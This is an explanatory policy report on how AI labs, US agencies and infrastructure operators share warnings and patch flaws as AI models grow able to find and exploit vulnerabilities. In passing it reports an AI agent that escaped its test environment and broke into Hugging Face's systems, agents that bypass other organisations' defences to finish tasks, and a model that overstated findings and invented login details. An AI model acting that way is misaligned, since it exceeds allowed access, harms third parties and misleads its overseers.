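# Building a National Cybersecurity Network for AI: What Coordination Between Government, AI Labs and Infrastructure Operators Needs

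## Who would a national cyber defence network for AI connect?

A national cyber defence network for AI connects AI companies, government agencies and the organisations that run essential services through standing arrangements to warn one another of attacks, repair flawed software and respond to intrusions. The United States began building one in June 2026, when AI models were finding software flaws faster than people could repair them. Parts of the network are much older, as the federal government has asked companies to work with it on protecting vital computer systems since a 1998 presidential directive. The newcomers are the frontier labs, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that develop the most capable AI models.

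A US statute of 2001 defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that losing them would debilitate national security, the economy or public health. Federal policy divides it into 16 sectors, including energy, water, financial services and health care. Critical infrastructure operators are the organisations that run these systems. Private companies own much of this infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), so the government is accountable to the public for risks in systems it does not control.

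### One flaw, from discovery to repair

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use. One vulnerability, known as Copy Fail, had been in Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, since 2017. It let anyone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of that machine. Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security firm Theori, suspected that others had neglected a certain kind of bug. According to Theori, its AI tool then searched the relevant part of the Linux code in about an hour, and Copy Fail was the most serious flaw it found.

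Theori followed the custom of coordinated disclosure, telling those who could fix the flaw before telling the public. On March 23, 2026 it reported the flaw to the security team for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. On April 1 the kernel's developers added a patch, a software change that removes a vulnerability, to their public code. Most organisations, however, get the kernel through a distribution, a packaged version of Linux from a supplier such as Red Hat or SUSE, and each supplier has to build the patch into its own versions and send it out. The Record's *Nearly every Linux system built since 2017 vulnerable to ‘Copy Fail’ flaw* reports that patches began to reach users only on April 30.

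That was a day too late, because Theori had published the flaw on April 29 together with a working exploit, code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Theori wrote that the major distributions had released patches by then, but CERT-EU, the European Union's cyber defence team, recorded in *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel (“Copy Fail”)* (2026) that no distribution had shipped a fixed kernel. The fix had been in public code for four weeks, where an attentive attacker could study it, while the machines remained vulnerable.

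Solar Designer (2026), a security developer who helps run the private mailing list on which distributors hear of serious Linux flaws in advance, attributed the gap to nobody having told the list about Copy Fail. The kernel team had publicly given the flaw a severity score of 7.8 out of 10 on April 25, but it scored 168 flaws that day, between 7.1 and 9.8, and nothing distinguished Copy Fail from the rest. Theori could have written to the distributors itself, but researchers find that awkward because the kernel team and the distributors' list have different policies. Another security firm, Qualys, had announced in March that it would stop coordinating kernel flaws with the list for that reason.

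On May 1 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyber defence agency, added Copy Fail to its catalogue of flaws that attackers already use. Federal civilian agencies had until May 15 to patch, but CISA could only urge everyone else to do so, CyberInsider noted. The early harm seems to have been modest. Microsoft (2026) saw limited exploitation, mostly people testing the published code. A researcher at the security firm Rapid7 also said in CyberScoop's *‘Copy Fail’ is a real Linux security crisis wrapped in AI slop* that intruders needed some other way onto a machine before they could use Copy Fail.

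The last stage is installing the patch, which falls to whoever runs the machine. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerability Affecting Linux* (2026) lists the steps: finding out which kernel version is running, installing the supplier's update, restarting the machine if necessary and verifying that the update is in use. A patch protects only the systems whose operators have done this, and restarting a machine at a hospital or a power company can interrupt a service people depend on.

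### The private participants

Frontier labs learn before anyone else what the newest models can do, and they can use those models to examine other people's code on a very large scale. They can also see how customers use their models, so a lab may notice an attacker before the victim does. But a lab cannot change software that belongs to someone else, or tell which power station is running it.

Much of this software is open source, so anyone may read and reuse the code. Its maintainers, often volunteers, know why the code is written as it is and decide which changes to accept. They have little time to spare, and some asked Anthropic to slow the pace of its reports, according to Techzine. Commercial software vendors have paid staff and can send updates directly to customers. When a product's code is secret, usually only the vendor can write a proper patch.

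Operators know what each machine does and what would stop if they switched it off. Many rely on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and switches. In *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, testimony to a House subcommittee, Hinchman (2026), a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, counted over 153,000 drinking water systems and 16,500 wastewater systems. Many have too few staff and old equipment that cannot take modern protections, and cybersecurity competes with clean water rules for money. CISA's regional staff told GAO that even basics such as changing default passwords were a significant challenge. But only operators can take some of the steps needed in an attack. When a group linked to Iran hacked a Pennsylvania water system in November 2023, workers halted pumping at one station and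 ran the system by hand.

Information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs, let organisations in one industry exchange threat indicators. These are technical signs of an attack, such as a malicious address or file, that others can look for. The centres also pass on news. RH-ISAC, the centre for retailers and hotels, sent its members a notice about the Linux flaw, *Linux “Copy Fail” Vulnerability Enables Privilege Escalation Across Distributions*. Industry members mostly lead and fund these centres, as Visner (2026) told Congress on behalf of the space systems centre, so an ISAC's strength depends on its members' interest. The food and agriculture centre opened in 2002, closed in 2008 for lack of active users and returned in 2023 as part of the information technology industry's centre.

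### The public participants

On June 2, 2026, President Trump gave several federal agencies new tasks in Executive Order 14409 (EO 14409), *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse, with voluntary help from AI companies and operators, to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, check the findings and prioritise repairs. The White House launched the clearinghouse in July as Gold Eagle, which coordinates fixes but does not order companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). CISA had to issue directives for civilian federal systems and help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which AI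 models have cyber abilities above a classified threshold, which makes them covered frontier models. Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners, the organisations that get early access to strengthen their defences. The order does not require licences for AI models. It also makes AI-assisted break-ins a priority for federal prosecutors. It provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found it unclear how agencies would pay for the clearinghouse.

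These tasks are in addition to standing roles. The table is based on descriptions by GAO and the Congressional Research Service, with the NSA's general mission added.

| Public body | What it knows or can do that others cannot |
|---|---|
| CISA | Coordinates infrastructure protection across all sectors. Can order civilian federal agencies to fix a flaw. Can subpoena internet providers to learn who owns an exposed system. |
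| NSA | Gathers intelligence on foreign hackers and helps to defend military and intelligence networks. |
| Treasury | Acts as the federal partner of banks and other financial firms. |
| FBI | Investigates attackers and shares what it learns about them. |
| National Cyber Director | Advises the president on cyber policy and coordinates the national strategy. |
| Sector agencies | Know one industry well: the Department of Energy for power, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for water, the Department of Health and Human Services for hospitals. |
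| States | Share authority over local services such as water, and know the small operators that Washington rarely deals with. |

A sector agency may understand an industry but have limited power over it. The EPA has told GAO that federal water laws significantly limit what it can require of wastewater plants and small drinking water systems. States are also being given more work than some can handle. In March 2025, the Trump administration set out to move most infrastructure risk management to them. Some states had earlier declined to nominate sites for the federal list of critical assets, and several of those said they lacked the experts to model the effects of a failure.

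### Why they do not simply cooperate

A company deciding what to spend on security has reason to count only its own losses, even though a cyberattack on it could also harm other firms and the public. The Congressional Research Service shows how a private risk becomes a public one with the case of a fire at a small natural gas pumping station in rural Michigan in January 2019, on the coldest day of the year. The governor had to ask residents to turn down their thermostats to keep the gas network from collapsing, and carmakers stopped production for a time. The utility paid for its own damage, while other firms and the public bore the rest. A 2011 study found that infrastructure owners' calculation of their own losses was the biggest influence on what they spent to reduce risk, and that many of them thought the government would or should cover the wider cost of a terrorist attack.

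Sharing information has similar economics. An operator that admits to a weakness may have to pay for the repair, while most of the benefit goes to others. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development warned in 2019 that companies may prefer to free-ride, benefiting from the safer system without sharing their own information. Companies that take part do get benefits, such as government intelligence on threats and a chance to talk to officials outside the regulatory process, and in some industries these have been enough. A 2013 study found strong, active communities in fewer than half of the 16 sectors, chiefly where a solid trade or professional association faced a specific threat. That study predates today's AI models by a decade, and rigorous research on the question is scarce.

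Even when participants are willing, vulnerabilities are found faster than they are fixed. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, about one in eight (Anthropic, 2026). This ratio somewhat overstates the backlog, because some reports were only days old and 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside check and may include false alarms. Anthropic also does not measure whether patches have been installed. It says the bottleneck is how quickly people can sort and report flaws and then write and deploy patches. More searching by the labs adds to the backlog unless somebody also pays for more people to do this work.

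### Three problems that need different partners

"AI and cybersecurity" may refer to different problems. Kertai and Castro (2026), in *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense*, separate risks to AI systems from the risk that attackers will use AI tools against everything else. They argued in April 2026 that the federal government had worked mainly on protecting AI systems and had done relatively little about attackers who use AI. A third case, in which an AI system breaks into another system without being asked to, fits neither category well.

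Attackers who use AI are still criminals or foreign agents with familiar aims, but they are faster and more numerous. The evidence about them is divided among several organisations. A lab may have the attacker's account records, the victim has traces of the break-in, and the FBI or the NSA may know who is behind it. Most of EO 14409 addresses this problem.

AI agents can also cause intrusions. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. It may get past another organisation's defences because doing so helps it finish the task. The company that built or ran the agent has the best records of what happened, but it has to consider its own liability before telling anyone. The order's section on crime offers little help when nobody intended a break-in, because it deals with people who use AI to break in.

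AI labs also need protection from attacks. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, could run the model without the developer's safeguards. In a memorandum of June 5, 2026, the president told defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI technology. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering model details and threat data in federal systems may make those systems a target, so the network could itself add to the danger.

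### What the network has to do

Across all three problems, the work consists of four jobs: warning, finding and fixing flaws, reporting, and responding. Warning means getting news of a threat to people who can act on it while there is still time. Solar Designer asked for Linux distributors to get about a week's private notice before a serious flaw becomes public, which shows that even a short warning can be useful. Finding and fixing includes every step from searching code for flaws to restarting the patched machines, and no single participant is currently responsible for all of it.

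Victims and labs send reports to the government, which can then see whether one break-in is part of a larger campaign. In May 2026 national reporting rules were still being prepared, and Hinchman told Congress that the full scope of incidents was unknown. Once an intruder is inside, the operator isolates machines or runs the plant by hand, the lab closes the attacker's account if its model is involved, the FBI investigates, and CISA helps others check for the same intruder. There is disagreement over which agency should direct the whole response in a major attack.

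## What has AI changed about cyberattacks and defence?

AI has made it faster and cheaper to turn a software flaw into a working attack, and the strongest models can now break into a simulated company network without human guidance. It is less clear that recent models find many flaws that earlier ones would have missed. It is also unclear how much criminals and spies already use these abilities, because the most detailed figures on real break-ins stop at the end of 2025, before the largest improvements in the models' test results.

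### Exploiting flaws and finding them

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* recounts that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld it from general release and gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that they were most concerned about the model's ability to turn a flaw into a complete attack.

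In June, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, compared such claims with the public evidence. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into one index that mostly measures skill at building exploits. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (3 to 13 months at 90% confidence), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead. Some commentators had seen little difference between the two models, which Epoch AI attributed partly to tests of an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview and partly to benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum.

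Epoch AI was less sure about finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in usage credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding it unprompted. In curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms.

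The clearer gain was in sorting suspected flaws. Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than earlier models and judged severity better, partly because it could often confirm a flaw by building an exploit for it. That saves time for the people who check reports, who are already struggling with the repair backlog.

Some of these tests have become too easy for later models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in one browser component, but only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The lower score probably better indicates how the model would do with a flaw that has just become public. On another benchmark, ExploitGym, it scored 42.4%. Epoch AI had assumed that only about 65% of the flaws in that set can be exploited in the required way, so the score would be about two thirds of the possible maximum.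 In the security firm Irregular's tests on current products, the model found and exploited a flaw in a common browser, according to *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The testers had switched off one of the browser's protections, so a real attack would have needed a further exploit.

### Breaking into whole networks

An attack on an organisation usually takes more than one exploit. The intruder has to move from machine to machine and follow a plan for hours or days. The UK government's AI Security Institute tracks how well AI models can do this by the length of the cyber tasks they can finish alone, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing about threefold a year. In February 2026 it shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or about sixfold growth a year. The institute's *How fast is autonomous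 AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, but leaves open whether a new and faster trend has begun.

The institute also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into from start to finish. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. In three of ten attempts, it also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that every other model had failed to complete. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reported that it was the first model to clear both of the ranges the institute then had.

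On December 1 the institute published results from Zero Energy, a much harder range that it had spent five months designing, building and securing with the security firm SpecterOps. The network follows many recommended defensive practices and, unlike the earlier ranges, has no weak path planted for a model to find. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, broke in on all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, against 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

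This result may not carry over to real companies. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so a member of the public would not get the same help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might have noticed an intruder during those 15 hours. The safeguards are imperfect, though. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get round them, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

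OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cyber ability. It gives this rating to models it considers able to exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. The AI Security Institute's results support the rating.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude models to try to spy on about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. People chose the targets, built the system that directed the model and approved the main steps, including the move from scouting to breaking in and the choice of what to steal. The model also overstated its findings and sometimes made up login details, so somebody had to check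 its results.

Some outside researchers were not convinced by Anthropic's account. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Others complained that Anthropic had published no threat indicators, so other defenders could not check its account.

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes two later cases. In July an AI lab's own agent escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had ordered an attack. By mid-August suspected Chinese state actors had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in one Asian country. Booz Allen is a defence contractor that wants the United States to speed up work on AI attack and defence, so its claim that autonomous attack "has arrived" needs support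 from other sources.

The broadest evidence on actual break-ins is less alarming but older. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, spent over 500,000 hours investigating incidents in 2025. It found attackers using AI to research targets, deceive people and write malicious software. Even so, Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and attributes the vast majority to human and systemic failures. Attackers got in through exploits in 32% of intrusions and through deceptive phone calls, the next most common method, in 11%.

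Some of the acceleration has no obvious connection to AI. Often one criminal group breaks in and another does the damage. The median time between the break-in and the hand-over to the second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant attributes this to closer cooperation, since the first group now installs the second group's tools during the break-in instead of selling access later.

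### When the exploit comes before the patch

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the mean time to exploit a vulnerability was about minus seven days in 2025, meaning that attacks began, on average, about a week before a patch was released. The measure counts the days from a patch's release to the first known attack, and covers only vulnerabilities that attackers used. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and minus one in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

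Because this is a mean, a few extreme cases can shift it greatly. Suppose attackers first used four flaws 40 days before the patch, 2 days before it, 4 days after it and 10 days after it. The mean is minus seven days, yet a prompt operator could have patched in time in two of the four cases. The security firm Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* shows a similar spread in a different measure, the time for a flaw to enter CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5, while the mean fell from 61 days to 28.5. Most flaws also never enter such statistics, since by Rapid7's count attackers exploited 0.8% of disclosed flaws in 2025.

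The minus seven therefore does not measure what AI can do. A good deal of it is due to zero-days, flaws that attackers use before a patch is public, and faster patching does not help against these until a patch exists. Google counted 90 zero-days in 2025, up from 78 the year before, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026). Google could attribute 42 of them, including 18 that were definitely or likely the work of companies that sell surveillance tools.

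A patch does help against attackers who start exploiting a flaw after the patch is released. Help Net Security reports that at least two groups used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server software as a zero-day in 2025, and three more began after Microsoft released patches in late July. AI seems most likely to add to this later group, because a published patch shows where the flaw was and the newest models are good at turning a known flaw into an exploit.

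### One patch, two networks

An example with invented numbers shows how faster exploits affect different operators. A supplier releases a patch on day 0 for software that a power company uses in both its office network and a plant's control system. The company updates the office network on day 5, but it can stop the control system only once a quarter, next on day 60. Each system is exposed from the moment attackers have an exploit until the company installs the patch.

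| When attackers have an exploit | Office network exposed for | Control system exposed for |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days after the patch | 0 days | 30 days |
| 6 hours after the patch | 4¾ days | 59¾ days |
| 7 days before the patch | 12 days | 67 days |

When exploits took a month, updating the office within a week was good enough. When an exploit takes six hours, the same routine leaves the office open to attack for most of a week. If the company updated the office within six hours, it would close the gap in the middle row completely and shorten the one in the bottom row to 7¼ days. Working faster would not help the control system, because its exposure depends on the date of the next stop.

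The number of flaws matters as well as the speed. A patch that arrives at a random point in a 91-day quarter waits about 45 days for the next quarterly stop. If 12 patches a quarter apply to the control system, it runs with an average of about six missing. If AI tools triple the number of flaws that people find and fix, that average rises to about 18. This would happen even if friendly researchers found every flaw.

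An attacker still has to reach an exposed system to compromise it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the Zero Energy result by warning all organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the advice to IT teams as exposing less to the internet and patching within hours. A plant like the one in the example can reduce its exposure but can't patch that quickly.

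### Do defenders gain more in the long run?

There is a serious case that AI helps defenders more than attackers. Once a flaw is fixed, it is gone for everybody who installs the update, and an attacker has to look for another. When searching takes little effort, defenders can work through the flaws that have built up in old code and check new code before anyone runs it. Attackers would then be searching code that equally good tools had already searched. The curl result fits this argument, as a very capable model found almost nothing in code that other tools had checked repeatedly. However, curl is only one library, with unusually careful maintainers, and a stronger model may yet find more.

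On August 27, 2026, more than 100 companies and organisations signed an open letter on AI-powered cyber defence. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Visa, Mastercard and the security firm CrowdStrike, according to Otto (2026) in *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*. About a week later, OpenAI put the number at more than 150. The letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, predicts that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread and sophisticated "in the coming months". Until then, the signatories see a "defenders' window" in which AI can help fix weaknesses that have accumulated for years. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman went further in *The Defender’s Window*, arguing that companies that act decisively can make the internet more secure than it has ever been.

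The signatories want every organisation to treat cyber defence as urgently as an incident already under way. They ask security companies to help operators install AI tools and verify fixes, governments to pay for defence at essential services that lack staff or money, and frontier labs to provide model access, funding and training. Many signatories sell the products they recommend, which is a reason for some caution. A bigger weakness is that the letter sets no funding amounts or deadlines, so nobody can tell whether a signatory has done its part.

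How long the window lasts depends largely on when attackers can get similar models without safeguards. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall it. Through most of 2025, the best open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute put the gap at 4 to 7 months. The Chinese company Moonshot AI then published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. According to the institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Kimi performs about as well on three new cyber ranges as a model Anthropic had released five months earlier, in June. Neither model completed the institute's hardest range.

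A head start of 4 to 7 months is more than enough for the office network in the example, which needs five days. The control system has one to three planned stops in that time, but each patch has to be ready and tested before the stop, and the repair backlog makes delays likely. If a patch misses one stop, the flaw stays open for another three months, by which time an open-weight model may be able to exploit it.

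The window can also open again with each new closed model. The AI Security Institute found that the gap between open and closed models had broadly held as both improved, so each new closed model may find flaws that the previous one missed, which defenders would again have to fix before attackers exploit them. Defenders keep a lead as long as closed models stay ahead and the labs let defenders use them first. Organisations that can update their systems within days can use that lead each time.

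Both sides can therefore be right about different periods and different systems. Otto cites security experts who expect two to three years of upheaval. The plant in the example would have 8 to 12 planned stops in that time, enough to catch up if the patches exist and its equipment can take them. Browsers and cloud services should benefit much sooner because their suppliers can update them centrally.

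For the months in between, the signatories advise operators to use compensating controls wherever patching would disrupt an essential service. These are other protections, such as cutting a machine off from the internet or limiting who can connect to it. Zero Energy gives operators reason not to rely on these controls alone, because its stronger controls did not keep the models out. For a plant that cannot patch until spring, it would be more useful to know whether an alert security team with its own AI tools would have stopped them. The test did not measure this, because nobody was defending the network while the models worked.

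## What should labs, government and operators tell one another?

Labs, government agencies and operators should each share what the receiver needs in order to act, which is usually much less than the sender knows. A water company can block an attacker's internet address without learning whose customer the attacker was or how an intelligence agency found the address. Sharing what unreleased AI models can do is harder, because attackers may also learn where to look from a useful warning. This problem became public in late November 2026, when rumours spread that AI labs had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent it.

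### What each participant knows

| Information | Who has it | Who needs it, and how soon | What disclosure could harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat indicators | Operators, security firms, labs | Every likely target, within minutes or hours | Little, though attackers who see the list will switch to new addresses and files |
| Misuse of an AI model | The lab that runs the model | Other labs and CISA, within about a day; the FBI at once if there is a victim | Customers' privacy; the lab's methods of detection |
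| Abilities of an unreleased model | The lab that built it | Agencies and software makers, weeks before release; operators, as practical advice | Trade secrets; hints for attackers |
| Intelligence on foreign hackers | NSA, FBI | Likely targets, before or during an attack | Secret sources |
| An attack on an operator | The operator | CISA and others with the same equipment, within hours | Reputation; exposure to lawsuits; a weakness that is still open |

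The times are based on judgements about how quickly each kind of information loses its value. Reports of individual software flaws go through other channels because the people who can write a patch need them first.

In a hypothetical case, a lab notices that one account has asked its model to write code for a brand of pump controller that many water companies use. The lab closes the account and sends CISA the internet addresses the account used and samples of the code, but not the customer's name. CISA passes them to the water industry's ISAC, whose members search their logs. One utility finds a connection from one of those addresses two nights earlier and reports it. The NSA links the address to a foreign group it already follows, and the FBI gets a court order to find out who paid for the account. The lab then looks for other accounts used in the same way.

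If the news takes a week to reach the utility, the intruder may have spent that week inside the plant. Some of the steps are also debatable. If the lab closes the account at once, it stops helping the attacker but also warns them, and the FBI might have preferred to watch for longer.

A single lab may see only part of what an attacker does with AI. GAO's November 2026 technology assessment, *AI and Cybersecurity*, describes an unskilled attacker who used several commercial AI services in a widespread campaign in February. The attacker reportedly got into devices that had weak passwords and no second login step. Each AI company could see only the requests to its own service, so labs need to share what they see with one another as well as with the government.

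In another of GAO's examples, from June, an attacker set several AI agents to test malicious code against different security products, looking for ways to avoid detection. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on threat indicators such as digital fingerprints, which defenders often use to recognise malicious files. A file's fingerprint changes whenever the file does, so a week-old list may miss the current version. A description of the attacker's method stays useful for longer, but somebody has to read it and adapt the defences, and many small operators have nobody to do that.

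### How the information travels

Operators usually share threat information through their ISAC. A member reports what it has seen, the centre's analysts check the report and remove the member's name if necessary, and the other members get an alert. In May 2026 eight of the largest US communications companies, including AT&T, Verizon and Comcast, set up a new ISAC for their industry, according to BriefGlance's *Telecom Giants Unite, Form C2 ISAC to Fight AI-Powered Cyber Threats* (2026). In September the Center for Internet Security (2026), a non-profit, announced a pilot with OpenAI and the Multi-State ISAC, which serves state and local governments. The partners want to find out how AI can help these governments and infrastructure organisations respond to threats. The pilot could also give OpenAI regular contact with small public bodies it would otherwise rarely meet.

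CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which dates from 2021, brings together agencies, companies and foreign partners across industries to plan for attacks and respond to them. In January 2025, CISA published a voluntary playbook for sharing information through the collaborative when AI is involved (CISA, 2025). It explains how companies that develop, provide or adopt AI can report incidents in a form that others can act on. CISA wrote it mainly to make AI systems more resilient, well before any model could break into a simulated company network on its own, so it suits an attack on a chatbot better than a campaign in which AI attacks power companies.

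CISA runs a feed called Automated Indicator Sharing for simple threat indicators. A participant's computer sends an address or a file fingerprint in a standard format. CISA's system removes personal details unrelated to the threat and sends the indicator to the other participants, whose computers can block it before anyone reads a report. This speed helps against fast attacks, but only while attackers keep using the same addresses and files.

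Frontier labs exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members, who by then included Amazon and Meta, had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in AI models and their safeguards, attempts to break into or manipulate the models, and abilities that could cause serious harm. Such an agreement could help against an attacker who spreads work across several AI services. The labs do not publish what they exchange, so outsiders cannot tell how often they use it. Operators do not belong to the Forum and depend on a lab or an agency to pass warnings on.

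Labs also publish threat reports, but these tend to come late because a lab usually finishes its investigation first. The lab also chooses what to include. Anthropic's account of the Chinese spying campaign, for example, left out the threat indicators that operators would have needed to search their systems for the same group.

Government has to share intelligence on foreign hackers with companies. The NSA set up an Artificial Intelligence Security Center to use its intelligence in working with others to protect the country's AI systems. Before an agency can warn people who have no security clearance, it has to remove anything that might reveal its source. This takes time, and the resulting warning may be too vague to use. A warning that gives an address to block, with no explanation, is often more useful than a detailed briefing that only one person at a power company is allowed to attend.

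Information about what unreleased models can do passes mostly between labs and the government. Developers may give agencies early access under EO 14409, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation leads a taskforce that tests models for national security risks. More than ten agencies had joined the taskforce by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. GAO found no widely accepted criteria for assessing how good generative AI is at attack or defence, so two labs may mean different things when they warn of a dangerous model. These warnings are also most useful in the first few months. Most assessments suggest that China already has models with similar cyber abilities or will have them in slightly less than a year, according to CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*.

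Kertai and Castro proposed shared "pipelines" to give agencies early insight into new AI-enabled attack methods, and test environments where agencies and labs would try models against realistic attacks. The government would learn more, but someone would still have to turn a test result into advice for a plant manager, such as which machines to disconnect first.

CISA is the obvious agency to do this, but it is not part of the AI task force the White House formed in October 2026. Experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) thought the group could have trouble working with operators as a result. On November 12 the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which cited Reuters.

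### The planned centre for AI threats

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration proposed that the Department of Homeland Security create an AI-ISAC to share information about AI threats across all critical infrastructure sectors. Cybersecurity Dive noted that it would be the first ISAC not tied to a particular sector.

The AI information-sharing centre did not yet exist in February 2026. At an industry event on February 3, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described "an ongoing policy dialogue" about it, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). He told reporters that there was no timeline and that agencies were still reviewing a draft memo with a couple of options, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Andersen wanted to get the design right so that AI companies would not feel they had to build a parallel group later. There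 is no sign that the government has opened the centre since then.

Confusingly, another organisation already uses the name AI-ISAC. The International Association of Certified ISAOs (IACI), which works with information sharing groups, announced the launch of its own centre at the Kennedy Space Center in October 2025 (*Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center*, 2025). That centre seems to have no connection with the government's plan.

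IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's centre for sharing threat information, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* for using existing industry centres. It has an interest in this, since a new centre could compete with it for members and attention. But for attacks on ordinary systems, the argument is good. The people who have to block an AI-assisted attack on a bank or a waterworks already have a centre for their industry, and a small utility will struggle to follow a second one.

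A separate centre makes more sense for threats to the labs themselves, such as the theft of model weights. It could also be the single point of contact for warnings that concern several industries. A lab that spots an attacker often cannot tell whether the target is a hospital or a gas company, and should not have to work out which ISAC to call. The centre could do that and leave the existing ISACs to pass the warning to their members.

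### Does sharing work?

CISA's automated feed has a poor record. In 2020 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the feed's indicators often lacked the background defenders needed to decide what to do about them. The inspector general's *CISA Faces Challenges Sharing Cyber Threat Information as Required by the Cybersecurity Act of 2015* (2024) found that the number of indicators shared through the feed fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because a federal agency had stopped contributing over security concerns. CISA also had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors.

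These figures measure activity, not protection. A feed could lose millions of indicators and still be useful if most of them were stale, and a large feed may stop very few attacks. But the fall suggests that the feed depended on a few large contributors. It also predates the strongest AI models, so it cannot show whether the greater danger they pose has made companies more willing to take part.

More recent evidence is mostly opinion. Several experts told GAO that insufficient data sharing was a key challenge, and better sharing is one of 16 policy options in GAO's November report. GAO drew on interviews, existing literature and a meeting of experts, and did not test whether more sharing would have prevented particular attacks. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports that some of the experts said companies were reluctant to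 share information about AI tools because they were unsure about legal liability.

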